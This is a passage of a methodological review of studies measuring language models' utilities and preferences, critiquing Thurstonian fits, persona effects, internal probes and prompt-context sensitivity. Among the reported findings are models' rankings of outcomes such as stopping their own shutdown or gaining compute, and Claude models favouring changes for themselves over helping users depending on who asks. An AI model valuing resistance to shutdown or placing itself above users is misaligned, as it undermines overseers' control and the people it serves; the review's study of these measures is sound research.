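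The crude chooser also does well on the other two measures. Its choices among three outcomes can form a cycle only if all three share a grade, which happens about once in 36 draws. It then chooses by coin toss, which produces a cycle a quarter of the time. The overall probability of a cycle is therefore 0.7%, compared with about 2.5% for GPT-4o. Its average confidence would be about 93%, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4o.

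GPT-4o probably makes finer distinctions than the crude chooser does, but the three scores can't show that. This matters because the most striking claims are about fine distinctions. The crude chooser would presumably give the same grade to saving ten people in Japan and ten in the United States, and so have no preference between them. A model could therefore score 92% overall even if its choices between countries were nearly random.

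Accuracy within a narrow domain is more informative. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models on outcomes that were all US policies, without outcomes like asteroids that make comparisons easy, and accuracy still averaged 92%. Six grades would again be enough to reach that score, but now the grades would have to reflect something about policy. A rough left–right scale might explain most of this accuracy. When Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of language models and simulated politicians for 150 policy proposals, a single dimension accounted for 74% of the variation.

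### What sets the size of a gap

The letter-counting program can also show what the gaps on a Thurstonian scale mean. Suppose it starts to miscount, and its errors on each description follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 letters. The description of the mug has 11 more letters than the description of the horse, so the gap between them is one standard deviation, and the program picks the mug about 76% of the time. If its errors become half as large, the gap becomes two standard deviations, and it picks the mug 92% of the time. The fitted gap has doubled even though the program's rule and the descriptions are the same.

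Because the scale measures gaps against the noise in the choices, a larger gap need not mean a stronger preference.

For a language model, some of the noise comes from the sampling temperature, which the researcher controls. If a model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer "A" 88% of the time at 0.5 and 62% of the time at 2. A fit that fixes every standard deviation at 1 would give utility gaps of 0.87, 1.66 and 0.44 for the same model and question.

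Scaling all the gaps between utilities by the same factor is mostly harmless. If every gap doubles, the slope in the exchange-rate formula doubles too, so the exchange rate stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures, although uniform scaling wouldn't change a correlation anyway.

Uneven noise is a bigger problem. A language model can compare 500 lives with 600 lives in the same country by looking at the numbers, so it may give the same answer nearly every time. When the lives are in different countries, it has to weigh the country as well as the number, and its answers may vary more. The Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own standard deviation, but here the noise depends on the pair, and the same outcome appears in both kinds of comparison. The fit therefore has to attribute some of the extra consistency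 in same-country answers to a larger difference in utility.

To interpret the gaps between utilities as strength of preference, we need a different kind of evidence, such as how much the chooser would give up or risk to get the better outcome. The lottery test provides some evidence of this kind, but its gambles are hypothetical too.

### Whose preferences would they be?

Even a perfect fit would not show whose ranking the utilities describe. Developers first train a language model to predict text by all kinds of writers, then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, point out that the preferences a model displays may belong to its persona, the character it is playing, rather than to the model itself. The utilities could instead describe the model's estimate of what people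 in general would choose.

We can separate these readings by changing the question:

| What the utilities describe | If the model plays another character | If the prompt asks what most people would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own preferences | Part of the ranking should persist | Answers should change wherever the model disagrees with most people |
| The assistant's preferences | The ranking should change to suit the character | Answers should change wherever the assistant disagrees with most people |
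| An estimate of what people prefer | The ranking should change to suit the character | Answers should hardly change |

This is the test of discriminant validity that any measure of a model's preferences has to pass.

Mazeika and colleagues changed the model's character by starting the prompt with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Noise lowers correlations, so two sets of utilities would be unlikely to reach 0.98 unless both were very reliable. The procedure can therefore produce a stable utility function for a politician the model is imitating, so stability doesn't show that the preferences are the model's own.

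*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from instructions based on 24 invented profiles, such as a person who worries about the environment. The instructions gave the models recognisably different priorities, although the exact weights on those priorities varied between models and games.

This shows that the standard prompt measures the preferences of whichever character is answering, which by default is the assistant. The model may still have preferences of its own, just as an actor who can play a miser may be generous.

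The assistant may also treat the question as a request for advice. *Validity Without Ground Truth* points out that, in that case, an answer that conflicts with economic theory, such as valuing a larger good less than a smaller one it contains, is a mistake rather than an unusual preference.

There is less evidence on how models answer when asked what most people prefer. Mazeika and colleagues came close to this test when they simulated a citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six Americans whose profiles came largely from census data, and they recorded the majority vote. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B, answering normally, agreed with the majority on 73.2% of the test questions, which is well above chance but far from complete agreement. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the answers came from two different models and a panel of six can easily be unrepresentative.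 A better test would ask the same model what it prefers and what most people prefer, then check whether the two sets of answers differ more than repeated answers to the same question do.

The content of the rankings is some indirect evidence that the utilities are not estimates of what most people prefer. In GPT-4o's utilities, one atheist life is worth about ten Christian lives, which would be a strange estimate of most people's preferences in a largely religious world. The policy results also seem too partisan to be an estimate of the average American's views. Mazeika and colleagues found that most language models cluster in a region they describe as consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning bias. Both results fit better with the preferences of an assistant character, or with an estimate based on an unrepresentative group, such as people who write a lot online.

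The claim that GPT-4o is selfish looks weaker on the third reading, in which the model answers as a typical person would. The curves behind the claim include one labelled "You" and a separate one for "an AI agent developed by OpenAI". On this reading, "you" means the typical person. Most people would probably put their own health above a stranger's, so a model that imitates them would appear to put itself first.

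### How well a model can answer for people

The third reading is only plausible if models are good at estimating what people prefer. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories that each described a whole life in three to five paragraphs, including the person's job, family, income and death. About 3,000 Americans each answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for pairs of stories. The researchers then gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompting it to act as a member of the American population and to answer "A" or "B".

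GPT-5.4's choices between two lives predicted an American's choices better than another American's did. Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person roughly 66% of the time (0.33), or roughly 68% when it could reason first (0.36).

The researchers ran the experiment before they published the human data, so the model didn't get these answers from published results. GPT-5.4 doesn't have more insight into people than they have into themselves, but it was much more consistent. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. People also disagree with one another. After removing the noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 80% of people prefer the same story in a typical pair. A predictor that consistently picks the majority's choice will beat a randomly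 chosen person, who is sometimes careless and sometimes in the minority.

They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and in 92% when it reasoned first. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

GPT-5.4 also matched people on some trade-offs. The researchers varied income separately from the rest of each story, so they could express the value of its other features in terms of income. Plotted against each other, the human valuations of the 28 basic stories and those from GPT-5.4's direct answers lay close to a line with a slope of 1.00 (R² = 0.84). The direct answers also put the values of a longer life and of avoiding hardship at work within 50% of the human figures. With reasoning, the errors on these two estimates rose to between 50% and 150%.

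In the same regression, the stories' features also explained 52% of the variation in GPT-5.4's direct answers, compared with 20% of the variation in people's answers. A model imitating a typical person can therefore look more coherent than a real person. If GPT-4o were estimating what people prefer, we would expect the kind of good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found.

GPT-5.4 has no household income and won't die at 75, so it is hard to see how it could have its own preference between two such lives. But Abdel Haq and colleagues told it to answer as a person, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't tell GPT-4o to do that. The study by Abdel Haq and colleagues shows that a model can produce orderly choices by imitation, but not that models do so by default. They claim only that the model's answers carry information about human preferences, not that it understands them.

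The match also has limits. The order of the stories affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Telling the model a respondent's age, sex and family situation, and even the respondent's answers to an attitude questionnaire, did not meaningfully improve its performance.

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports much worse results for preferences about designs. The model's simulated preferences matched human ones about equally poorly whether it played a person described in detail or one with no described traits. Even when its choices matched people's, it gave different reasons, and it sometimes invented a task and praised a purely decorative element for helping with it. A model can therefore prefer the same option as people without sharing their reasons, and how well it imitates them depends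 on the subject.

### Looking for utilities inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities not only in the model's answers but also in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. They used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. They trained each probe on some of a model's preferences, then tested whether it could predict others from the model's activations on descriptions of individual outcomes. The probes did little better than chance in a version of Llama with one billion parameters, but they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities in the 70-billion-parameter version.

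This is relevant to Borsboom's demand for an attribute that causes the scores. However, a probe shows that the activations contain certain information, not that the model uses it to choose. The information may not be about value, either. If a model dislikes catastrophes, a probe could predict its utilities by detecting words about death and destruction.

Gilg and colleagues designed their experiments to address both objections. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B pairs of tasks, such as maths problems, writing requests and harmful requests, and had each model choose which one to carry out. They fitted utilities to choices from a pool of 6,000 tasks, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. For Gemma, removing any one of the five sources of tasks hardly changed the utilities of the remaining tasks (correlations of 0.93 to 0.99), so a task's utility did not depend heavily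 on which other tasks were in the pool.

A probe trained on Gemma's activations predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87, or 0.83 when the tasks were on topics it had not been trained on. To check whether the probe was only detecting what each task was about, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a passage is about. The probe trained on Gemma's activations performed better.

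They then told Gemma to play an evil character. Under the default assistant, the probe had scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under the evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe still scored harmful tasks lower, even though the encoder's input included the same instructions. So the first probe seems to track how much the current character favours a task, rather than just the task's content.

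Finally, they steered the network by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the steering, while steering in a random direction had no effect. This is much better evidence of an internal cause than a good fit is. In the letter-counting program, the only comparable internal cause is a count of letters.

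But the same cause seems to affect more than one character's choices. The assistant's probe had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's utilities, whereas a probe that simply reproduced the assistant's ranking should have had one of about −0.15, the correlation between the two characters' utilities. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but in all 42 pairings of seven characters, a probe trained on one character predicted the other's utilities better than the similarity between their utilities would suggest. Steering with the assistant's direction also changed every character's choices.

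If the model had one set of preferences beneath all its characters, the probes might have revealed a common pull towards it. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Their results fit better with a partly shared mechanism that represents what the current character favours. The model could use such a mechanism both when it answers as the assistant and when it estimates what a typical person would choose, so the experiments don't show which of these the model was doing.

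The probe may also measure something broader than preference. It was trained only on choices between tasks, yet it gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones. This could be because the model prefers telling the truth, or because the probe measures general approval or agreement.

Several findings held for only one model. Steering along the probe's direction didn't produce the same effect in Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default assistant couldn't predict the preferences of a version retrained to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model like Gemma may have to use a shared representation for different characters' preferences, while a larger one can keep them separate.

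### Why larger models agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities. They compared 21 models by cosine similarity, which is high when two models' utilities point in the same direction. They also measured how much each model's utilities differed from those of the four models closest to it in MMLU score. These differences were smaller for models with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.98.

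Some of this convergence would happen even if the models had shared a ranking all along, because larger models answer more consistently. If two small models answer almost at random and their utilities each have a reliability of 0.3, we shouldn't expect a correlation between them of more than 0.3. For two models with a reliability of 0.95, the limit is 0.95. Researchers could correct for this with the attenuation formula, and only an increase in the corrected correlations would suggest that the underlying rankings had grown more alike.

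Even if models' utilities do converge, there could be several explanations. Mazeika and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as a cause. They accept that one could call the result training-data bias, but argue that utilities matter more than simple biases because they have more structure and a model can maximise them. However, that structure doesn't show whether the utilities describe the model's own preferences or its estimates of human preferences. Models that estimate human preferences should also converge as their estimates improve, just as students' answers to geography questions converge as they learn more.

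The assistant reading also predicts agreement between models, because companies train their chatbots to be similarly helpful and inoffensive. We could test this by comparing models before they receive that training. If the training causes the agreement, the earlier versions should agree less, even after correcting for noise. If the models learn a shared picture of human preferences from text, they should already show much of the agreement before that training.

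### The dispute over the prompt

After *Utility Engineering* appeared, critics argued online that its prompt poses a different question from the one the paper assumes. The prompt describes two observations without stating that choosing one prevents the other. Suppose the options are "A stranger is saved from a terminal illness" and "You receive $5,000". If you have to decide which of these will happen, choosing the money means letting the stranger die. If you are only saying which piece of news you would rather hear, the money is a reasonable answer. Doctors save strangers every day, so you would learn little from the first item, and preferring the second doesn't harm anyone.

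The critics therefore object to the paper's statement that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Most readers would take this to mean that GPT-4o would sacrifice the ten Americans if it could decide, or would advise a hospital or an aid agency to do so, but the experiment didn't test either of these.

Defenders reply that the prompt is meant to work this way. It has the model compare two states of the world against an assumed baseline, and they consider "valuing" lives a fair description of the result. They also argue that the ambiguity matters little when both options are about saving lives, because the comparison naturally reads as a choice between two groups of patients. Terminal illness exists everywhere, so mentioning terminally ill people in a country shouldn't much change the model's assumptions about that country. Researchers can also specify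 that the patients "would otherwise die", so that the model doesn't have to estimate how good their healthcare is.

That addition helps with the baseline, but it still doesn't say what happens to the patients in the other option. A clearer prompt would state who lives and who dies in each option. This rewording should make little difference to the exchange rates if GPT-4o was already choosing whom to save, but it could change them a great deal if GPT-4o was comparing pieces of news.

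A second objection is that forced choice produces an answer even from someone who rejects the question. A person asked to rank the lives of Nigerians and Americans might find the question offensive and tick a box to finish the survey. Defenders respond that the fit already treats a respondent who picks at random, or always picks "A", as indifferent. This works only if the unwilling respondent's answers follow no pattern beyond the position of the options. If the respondent falls back on some other consistent rule, such as choosing the country that seems poorer, the rule will show up in the fit as a preference.

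The two sides also disagree about how much hypothetical answers matter. Nothing is at stake in the questionnaire, and its wording makes that obvious. Defenders point out that we would worry about a man who said he hated people from a certain country, even if we had no evidence that he would ever hurt one. They add that a language model acts by producing text, so its answers are a form of behaviour. But we worry about the man because we think people's declared hatreds tend to affect how they treat others. Critics doubt that a language model's questionnaire answers are linked in this way to its conduct elsewhere.

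## Do the utilities stay the same when the prompt changes?

If GPT-4o ranks Japanese lives above American ones because of a stable preference, the ranking should stay the same when the prompt changes but the two outcomes don't. Researchers have tried many such changes, from swapping the order of the options to putting the question in a news article.

### Swapping the options

Mazeika and colleagues found that asking the same question more than their usual 20 times, with no change to the prompt, made little difference to the utilities.

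The order of the options has a larger effect. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite between two outcomes (neither got 70% of its answers), it often answered "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B" in such cases. Larger models more often pick the same outcome in both orders.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model uses these habits to express indifference when the prompt doesn't let it do so directly. A model with no preference still has to answer with a letter, and it can simply give the same one every time. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a tie. They cite as evidence that averaging gives better predictions, and that GPT-4o chose firmly between a car and cash once the amount was changed from $3,000 to $1,000 or $10,000.

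But a model with a real, slight preference can give the same answers if it also tends to pick one letter. Suppose a model would choose x over y 69% of the time if position had no effect, which corresponds to a utility gap of half a standard deviation of the noise. If it also has a bias towards "A" worth two standard deviations, it chooses x 99% of the time when x is option A and 7% when x is option B. The average is 53%, so the fitted utilities would show almost no preference. With the same bias and a utility gap of four standard deviations, the average would still be 99%. Averaging therefore moves close choices towards 50% but barely changes easy ones, and the choice between equal numbers of lives in two countries is probably close.

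Averaging cancels the effect of position whether the model is indifferent or tends to pick a particular letter. We would expect predictions to improve in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show which account is right.

A finer series of questions could distinguish indifference from a pull towards "A". If GPT-4o is indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer $4,000 to the car, because it presumably prefers $4,000 to $3,000. If it answers "A" in both orders for every amount from $2,000 to $8,000, it can't be indifferent in all those cases, because it would then have to be indifferent between $2,000 and $8,000. The wider that range, the stronger the pull towards "A" would be. The amounts in the published example, $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, are too far apart to measure this.

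### Rewording, translating and relabelling

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini survived five kinds of superficial change:

| Change | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish |
| Syntax | Capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors |
| Phrasing | For example, "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?" |
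| Labels | A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Red/Blue and Alpha/Beta |
| Unrelated text | A log of software repairs placed before the question |

For each kind of change, they fitted utilities to every version of the prompt and correlated them. They plotted the results as coloured grids and described the correlations as strong throughout. They also included random utilities for comparison, but these would have a correlation of about zero with any others, so the comparison shows only that the agreement is better than chance.

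A high correlation over a wide list of outcomes can also hide large changes in how a model ranks similar outcomes. Suppose 95% of the variance in a model's utilities comes from differences between domains, such as the gap between curing a disease and owing money, and 5% comes from differences within them. If a new prompt shuffled the utilities within every domain, the correlation between the old and new utilities would still be about 0.95. Exchange rates between lives in different countries depend on differences within a single domain, so these checks provide little evidence about whether those rates are stable.

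In the software test, the researchers showed the model a faulty program and the model's own attempt to fix it before asking about its preferences. They also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes while revealing more of the log in ten stages, and they report minimal drift. For GPT-4o mini, lines fitted to the seven utilities had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per stage, the steepest adds up to a change of about 0.6 by the last stage, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. That change is small for the scale, but a gap of 0.23 can correspond to a ten-to-one exchange rate.

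These changes are also mild because a typing error or a repair log has no bearing on which outcome is better. The checks show that irrelevant details mostly don't affect the utilities, but a model may still respond to details that it treats as relevant.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, varied the answers a model could give. Their most direct test of the exchange rates used GPT-4o, the same eleven countries and the same temperature of 1.0. They asked the model to compare the value of lives in every pair of countries, in both orders and three times over. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other used a four-point scale that forced GPT-4o to lean one way.

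On the four-point scale, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all the countries got the same score.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking comes largely from how the question is asked. The opposite interpretation is that "No preference" is just what a well-trained chatbot says about the value of human lives. On that view, the forced choice is useful because it reveals preferences that the polite answer hides, much as an employer's hiring record may be more informative than its equality statement. Mazeika and colleagues had already warned that GPT-4o might deny its ranking if asked directly.

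GPT-4o doesn't pick the middle of every scale. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4o, compared job applicants' letters on a five-point scale, and many ratings were well away from the midpoint. So "No preference" probably reflects something about how GPT-4o handles questions about lives.

GPT-4o could also value the lives equally and, when forced to choose, break ties with a rule such as favouring the poorer country. But a pure tie-breaker would only affect choices between equal numbers of lives. GPT-4o would still choose eleven lives over ten whichever countries they were in, so the fitted exchange rates would all be close to one. Rates of ten to one suggest that its forced answers involve more than tie-breaking, unless the numbers also had little effect on its answers.

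The experiment by Khan and colleagues can't distinguish between these accounts, because it averaged ratings for each country and didn't estimate exchange rates. A more informative version would keep the neutral option and vary the number of lives. If GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should choose one Japanese life over five American lives even when it could say "No preference". If it chose the five American lives, the forced choice would have produced the ten-to-one rate.

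The rest of their study covers survey questions and ratings. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, either by listing the answers in reverse or by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of people's average answers across 15 countries. A change of format could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference in opinion between countries.

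For the job letters, they had GPT-4o rewrite real applications in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then said which version they preferred. Khan and colleagues made four changes to the task:

- They asked for a separate rating of each letter instead of a comparison.
- They changed the number of points on the scale.
- They asked for reasons before the rating.
- They told the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

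Each change to the prompt shifted the ratings on three or four of the six cultural dimensions studied (at the 1% significance level). Asking for reasons produced some of the largest shifts, especially between letters that stressed long-term goals and letters that stressed short-term goals.

Some of this instability is unsurprising because the two letters had the same content, so the models may not have strongly preferred either one, and weak preferences are easy to change. A career coach and a hiring manager may also have good reason to judge a letter differently. The opinion questions used rating scales rather than choices between two outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that researchers turned to pairwise choice partly because models use rating scales inconsistently. Unstable ratings are therefore weak evidence that pairwise choices are unstable.

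### Putting the question inside a task

Trhlik and colleagues kept the pairwise choice format but varied the deployment context, which is the task the question is embedded in. People rarely ask a chatbot which of two states of the world it prefers, but they do ask it to write things that involve such judgements. The five contexts were a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post, a video blog script, and the bare question, which the researchers call neutral. A line before the options set the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (roughly 500 words) before answering "A" or "B". The researchers report that the main patterns also appeared when the model had to answer immediately.

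They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their list of 50 outcomes in six domains was short enough to ask about all 1,225 pairs. They asked about each pair ten times in each order in each of five contexts, which gave 122,500 answers per model. They then fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context.

The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed. On average, the rankings from two contexts had a correlation of 0.96. Within domains, the agreement was lower:

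| Domain | Example | Average correlation between contexts | Lowest for any model and pair of contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events | A nuclear war | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| AI agency | AI gains 100,000 advanced chips | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Money | You owe $10,000 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Self-preservation | Stopping the model's shutdown | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Animals | 100 elephants saved | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Human life | One death averted in a given region | 0.88 | 0.42 |

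The figures in the last column need some caution because each is the lowest of 50 correlations (ten pairs of contexts for each of five models), and picking the lowest exaggerates the effect of noise. The 0.42 for human life comes from Qwen, whose average in that domain was 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of the human-life outcomes barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 even between the two most different contexts.

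Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether each outcome's rank differed between contexts by more than chance would explain. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. This figure is high partly because each outcome was compared across ten pairs. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% showed a significant change, and the average change was 2.5 places out of 50.

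A small change in utilities can still reverse a judgement that people care about. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above averting one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other three contexts.

The researchers say that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the domains behind the most worrying claims about AI values. Their results support this better for human life than for self-preservation, where three of the five models ranked the outcomes in exactly the same order in every context and the low figure comes from Mistral. The self-preservation domain also contains only a handful of outcomes, so swapping two of them lowers the correlation sharply.

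The standard neutral prompt, which asks only the bare question, was one of the less typical contexts. Rankings changed most in comparisons involving the Reddit post, and second most in those involving the neutral prompt. Under the neutral prompt, the models also reasoned in a formal, heavily hedged style, somewhat like a school essay. Utilities from this prompt are therefore a poor estimate of the average across everyday tasks.

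### Comparing context with noise

To judge whether these shifts are large, we need to compare them with how much the answers change for less interesting reasons. Trhlik and colleagues did this in a separate experiment that retested an earlier claim that ChatGPT consistently favours the Global North. Their five models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, namely which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy.

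They ran the controls on Llama 3.3 70B. Switching between two contexts significantly changed its choices in 22 of 60 tests (37%), rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). With a significance threshold of 5%, about 5% of tests would be positive by chance, so temperature seems to have had no detectable effect and rewording little or none. This agrees with the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues, but passing those checks was not enough, because switching contexts changed the model's choices much more often.

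Across the five models, context significantly changed the answers in 40% of tests on matters of taste and 31% of tests on factual questions. A model's values shouldn't affect its answer about which country has the higher life expectancy, so part of the effect must be a general change in how the model answers, perhaps in how carefully it reasons or how early it commits to an answer. In the utility experiment, models writing a news article settled on an answer about halfway through their reasoning, while those given the neutral prompt did so in the last third.

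However, context did change the average gap between northern and southern countries more on matters of taste than on factual questions, by 1.9 places compared with 0.4.

### What happens to exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates were less stable than rankings. For each pair of outcomes, they calculated the exchange rate in each context by dividing one utility by the other, then compared the highest rate with the lowest. For the median pair, the highest was 2.47 times the lowest, on average across the five models. The median ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between two given contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

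These ratios depend on where the scale has its zero. A Thurstonian fit leaves the zero arbitrary, so the researchers assigned it to an outcome called "no change". Each ratio therefore compares how much better or worse than "no change" two outcomes are. This is a legitimate quantity, but it can change even if the difference between the two outcomes' utilities stays the same.

Suppose a model assigns a utility of 2 to curing a disease, 1 to receiving $1 million, and 0 to no change. The exchange rate between the cure and the money, measured relative to no change, is 2. When the question appears in a Reddit post, the model might favour no change more, raising its utility to 0.5 while the other two stay the same. Relative to no change, the cure then has a utility of 1.5 and the money 0.5, so the exchange rate rises to 3 even though the gap between the cure and the money is still 1.

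Ratios also become extreme when the outcome in the denominator is almost as good as no change. This probably explains some of the largest shifts, such as the changes of 155-fold or more in 5% of Mistral's pairs. The researchers got steadier results when they always divided by the utility of either $1 million or $100 million. The value of a human-life outcome then varied across contexts by a median of about 1.9-fold.

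We can't work out from these figures how much GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would vary, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated that rate from logarithmic curves, not by dividing one utility by another. Where a curve is shallow, a modest shift in utility can change the rate by far more than a factor of 2.47. To find out, someone would have to repeat the whole calculation in each context.

### Changing who asks

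AI companies have begun to run similar checks on their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model and its testing, reports the model's preferences over 3,600 tasks. Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks, told it the choice was entirely its own, and asked it to complete the one it preferred. The company then calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their results and serve the same purpose here as Thurstonian utilities.

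Anthropic compared this ranking with those from five other versions of the prompt. One was a casual paraphrase, one said that other AI agents would do the leftover tasks, and the other three asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging and most helpful, respectively. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, excluding the "helpful" version. Noise would explain some of the gap between these correlations and 1. If each ranking had a reliability of 0.9, for example, a correlation of 0.89 would be about as high as we could expect, and 0.73 would imply a true correlation of about 0.81.

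The ranking of tasks by helpfulness correlated only 0.48 with the ranking by preference. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, because it suggests that Claude Mythos Preview wasn't simply choosing the more helpful task when asked which it preferred.

The same model was much less steady when Anthropic asked it to trade its own interests against a user's. One option was a change the model had previously requested, such as having input into its training. The other was being helpful in a minor way, such as saving a user several hours. The table shows how often three Claude models chose the change for themselves:

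| Model | Plain question | Question from "the Anthropic model welfare team" | With an added note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(The card is inconsistent about Mythos Preview and in one passage gives the 83% and 91% the other way round. The order shown here is the only one that fits the company's statement that the ranking of the three models was the same under every framing.)

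One sentence about who was asking moved the overall rate by 24 percentage points, but rewording the questions had a much smaller effect. When Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wording and option orders, Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time.

People in experiments also tend to give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and a question from a welfare team is a strong hint about what the team wants to hear. But the hint could also make an honest answer more likely if the model otherwise assumes it should put users first. We can't tell from the percentages alone which framing produces answers closer to the model's preferences, or whether any does.

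Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published a month later, reports the same sensitivity to who is asking. Anthropic therefore treats comparisons between models, and between different requests, as more informative than the absolute rates. That seems reasonable as long as the order stays the same, but it means giving up claims such as exchange rates. Anthropic says it checked consistency across framings in some cases, but not whether the model defends its preferences and acts on them in different contexts.

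### Is context dependence a measurement error?

If context dependence is an error, researchers can treat it as they treat option order, by asking in many contexts and averaging the answers. The average gets closer to the model's true utilities when the effects of different contexts tend to cancel out. But when Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries, all five models shifted towards the Global South in the video script and towards the Global North under the neutral prompt. All three Claude models in the table also chose in their own favour more often when the welfare team asked. If effects are this systematic, the average depends on which contexts the researcher includes, and there is no obviously correct way to choose them.

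The other possibility is that preferences themselves depend on context, as many human preferences do. Someone who takes an umbrella on wet days and sunglasses on dry ones has stable preferences, but "you receive an umbrella" doesn't specify the weather. The outcomes in these experiments also leave out many details, and the model may fill them in based on the task. A video script is written in the first person, so the model might read "you receive $1 million" as referring to the presenter rather than itself. The model may even answer a different question from the one intended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked debts higher in the Reddit context, possibly because it was choosing the outcome that would make the better post.

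Trhlik and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. They point out that their conclusion holds either way, since the answers still depend on context. The distinction matters more for Mazeika and colleagues, who want to know what the model values. If a model tailors its answers to what it thinks a Reddit user wants, it may do the same for the author of a bare questionnaire, in which case the standard prompt would also measure a guess about the user.

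Researchers could test whether the model is guessing the user's preferences by asking it, in each context, which outcome the user would choose. If these predictions shifted across contexts in the same way as the model's own answers, guessing would be the simpler explanation. If its answers shifted but its predictions didn't, the context would have to be affecting something other than its guesses about the user.

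The broad order of outcomes is stable enough for a single utility function to summarise it, whatever explains the remaining shifts. For lives in different regions, stability varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept nearly the same order in every context, so a claim about its order needs little qualification, but a claim about Qwen's would have to name the context. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, so we don't know how much its ranking of countries changes with context.

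## Do different ways of asking yield the same utilities?

Trhlik and colleagues changed the task around the question but always asked for a choice between two outcomes. Choice is only one way to measure preferences. A person who would rather have a kayak than a coffee mug should also rate the kayak more highly, be willing to pay more for it and take a bigger risk to get it. If a language model's answers all reflect a single utility function, then choices, ratings, prices and lotteries should all recover that function. Psychologists call such agreement convergent validity.

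The methods can agree without producing the same numbers. Ratings only have to rank the outcomes in the same order as choices do, because the steps on a rating scale may not be equally large. Lotteries also determine the ratios between differences in utility, and prices can measure those differences in dollars. We should expect some mismatch from noise alone, because random error lowers the correlation between two sets of measurements. The attenuation formula gives the size of this effect.

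### Lotteries

The most favourable evidence comes from the lottery test by Mazeika and colleagues, which compares a gamble's fitted utility with the expected utility of its prizes. Suppose $100 has a utility of 0.8 and receiving nothing has a utility of −0.6. A 50–50 gamble between them has an expected utility of 0.1. If the utility fitted to the model's choices is −0.2, the error is 0.3.

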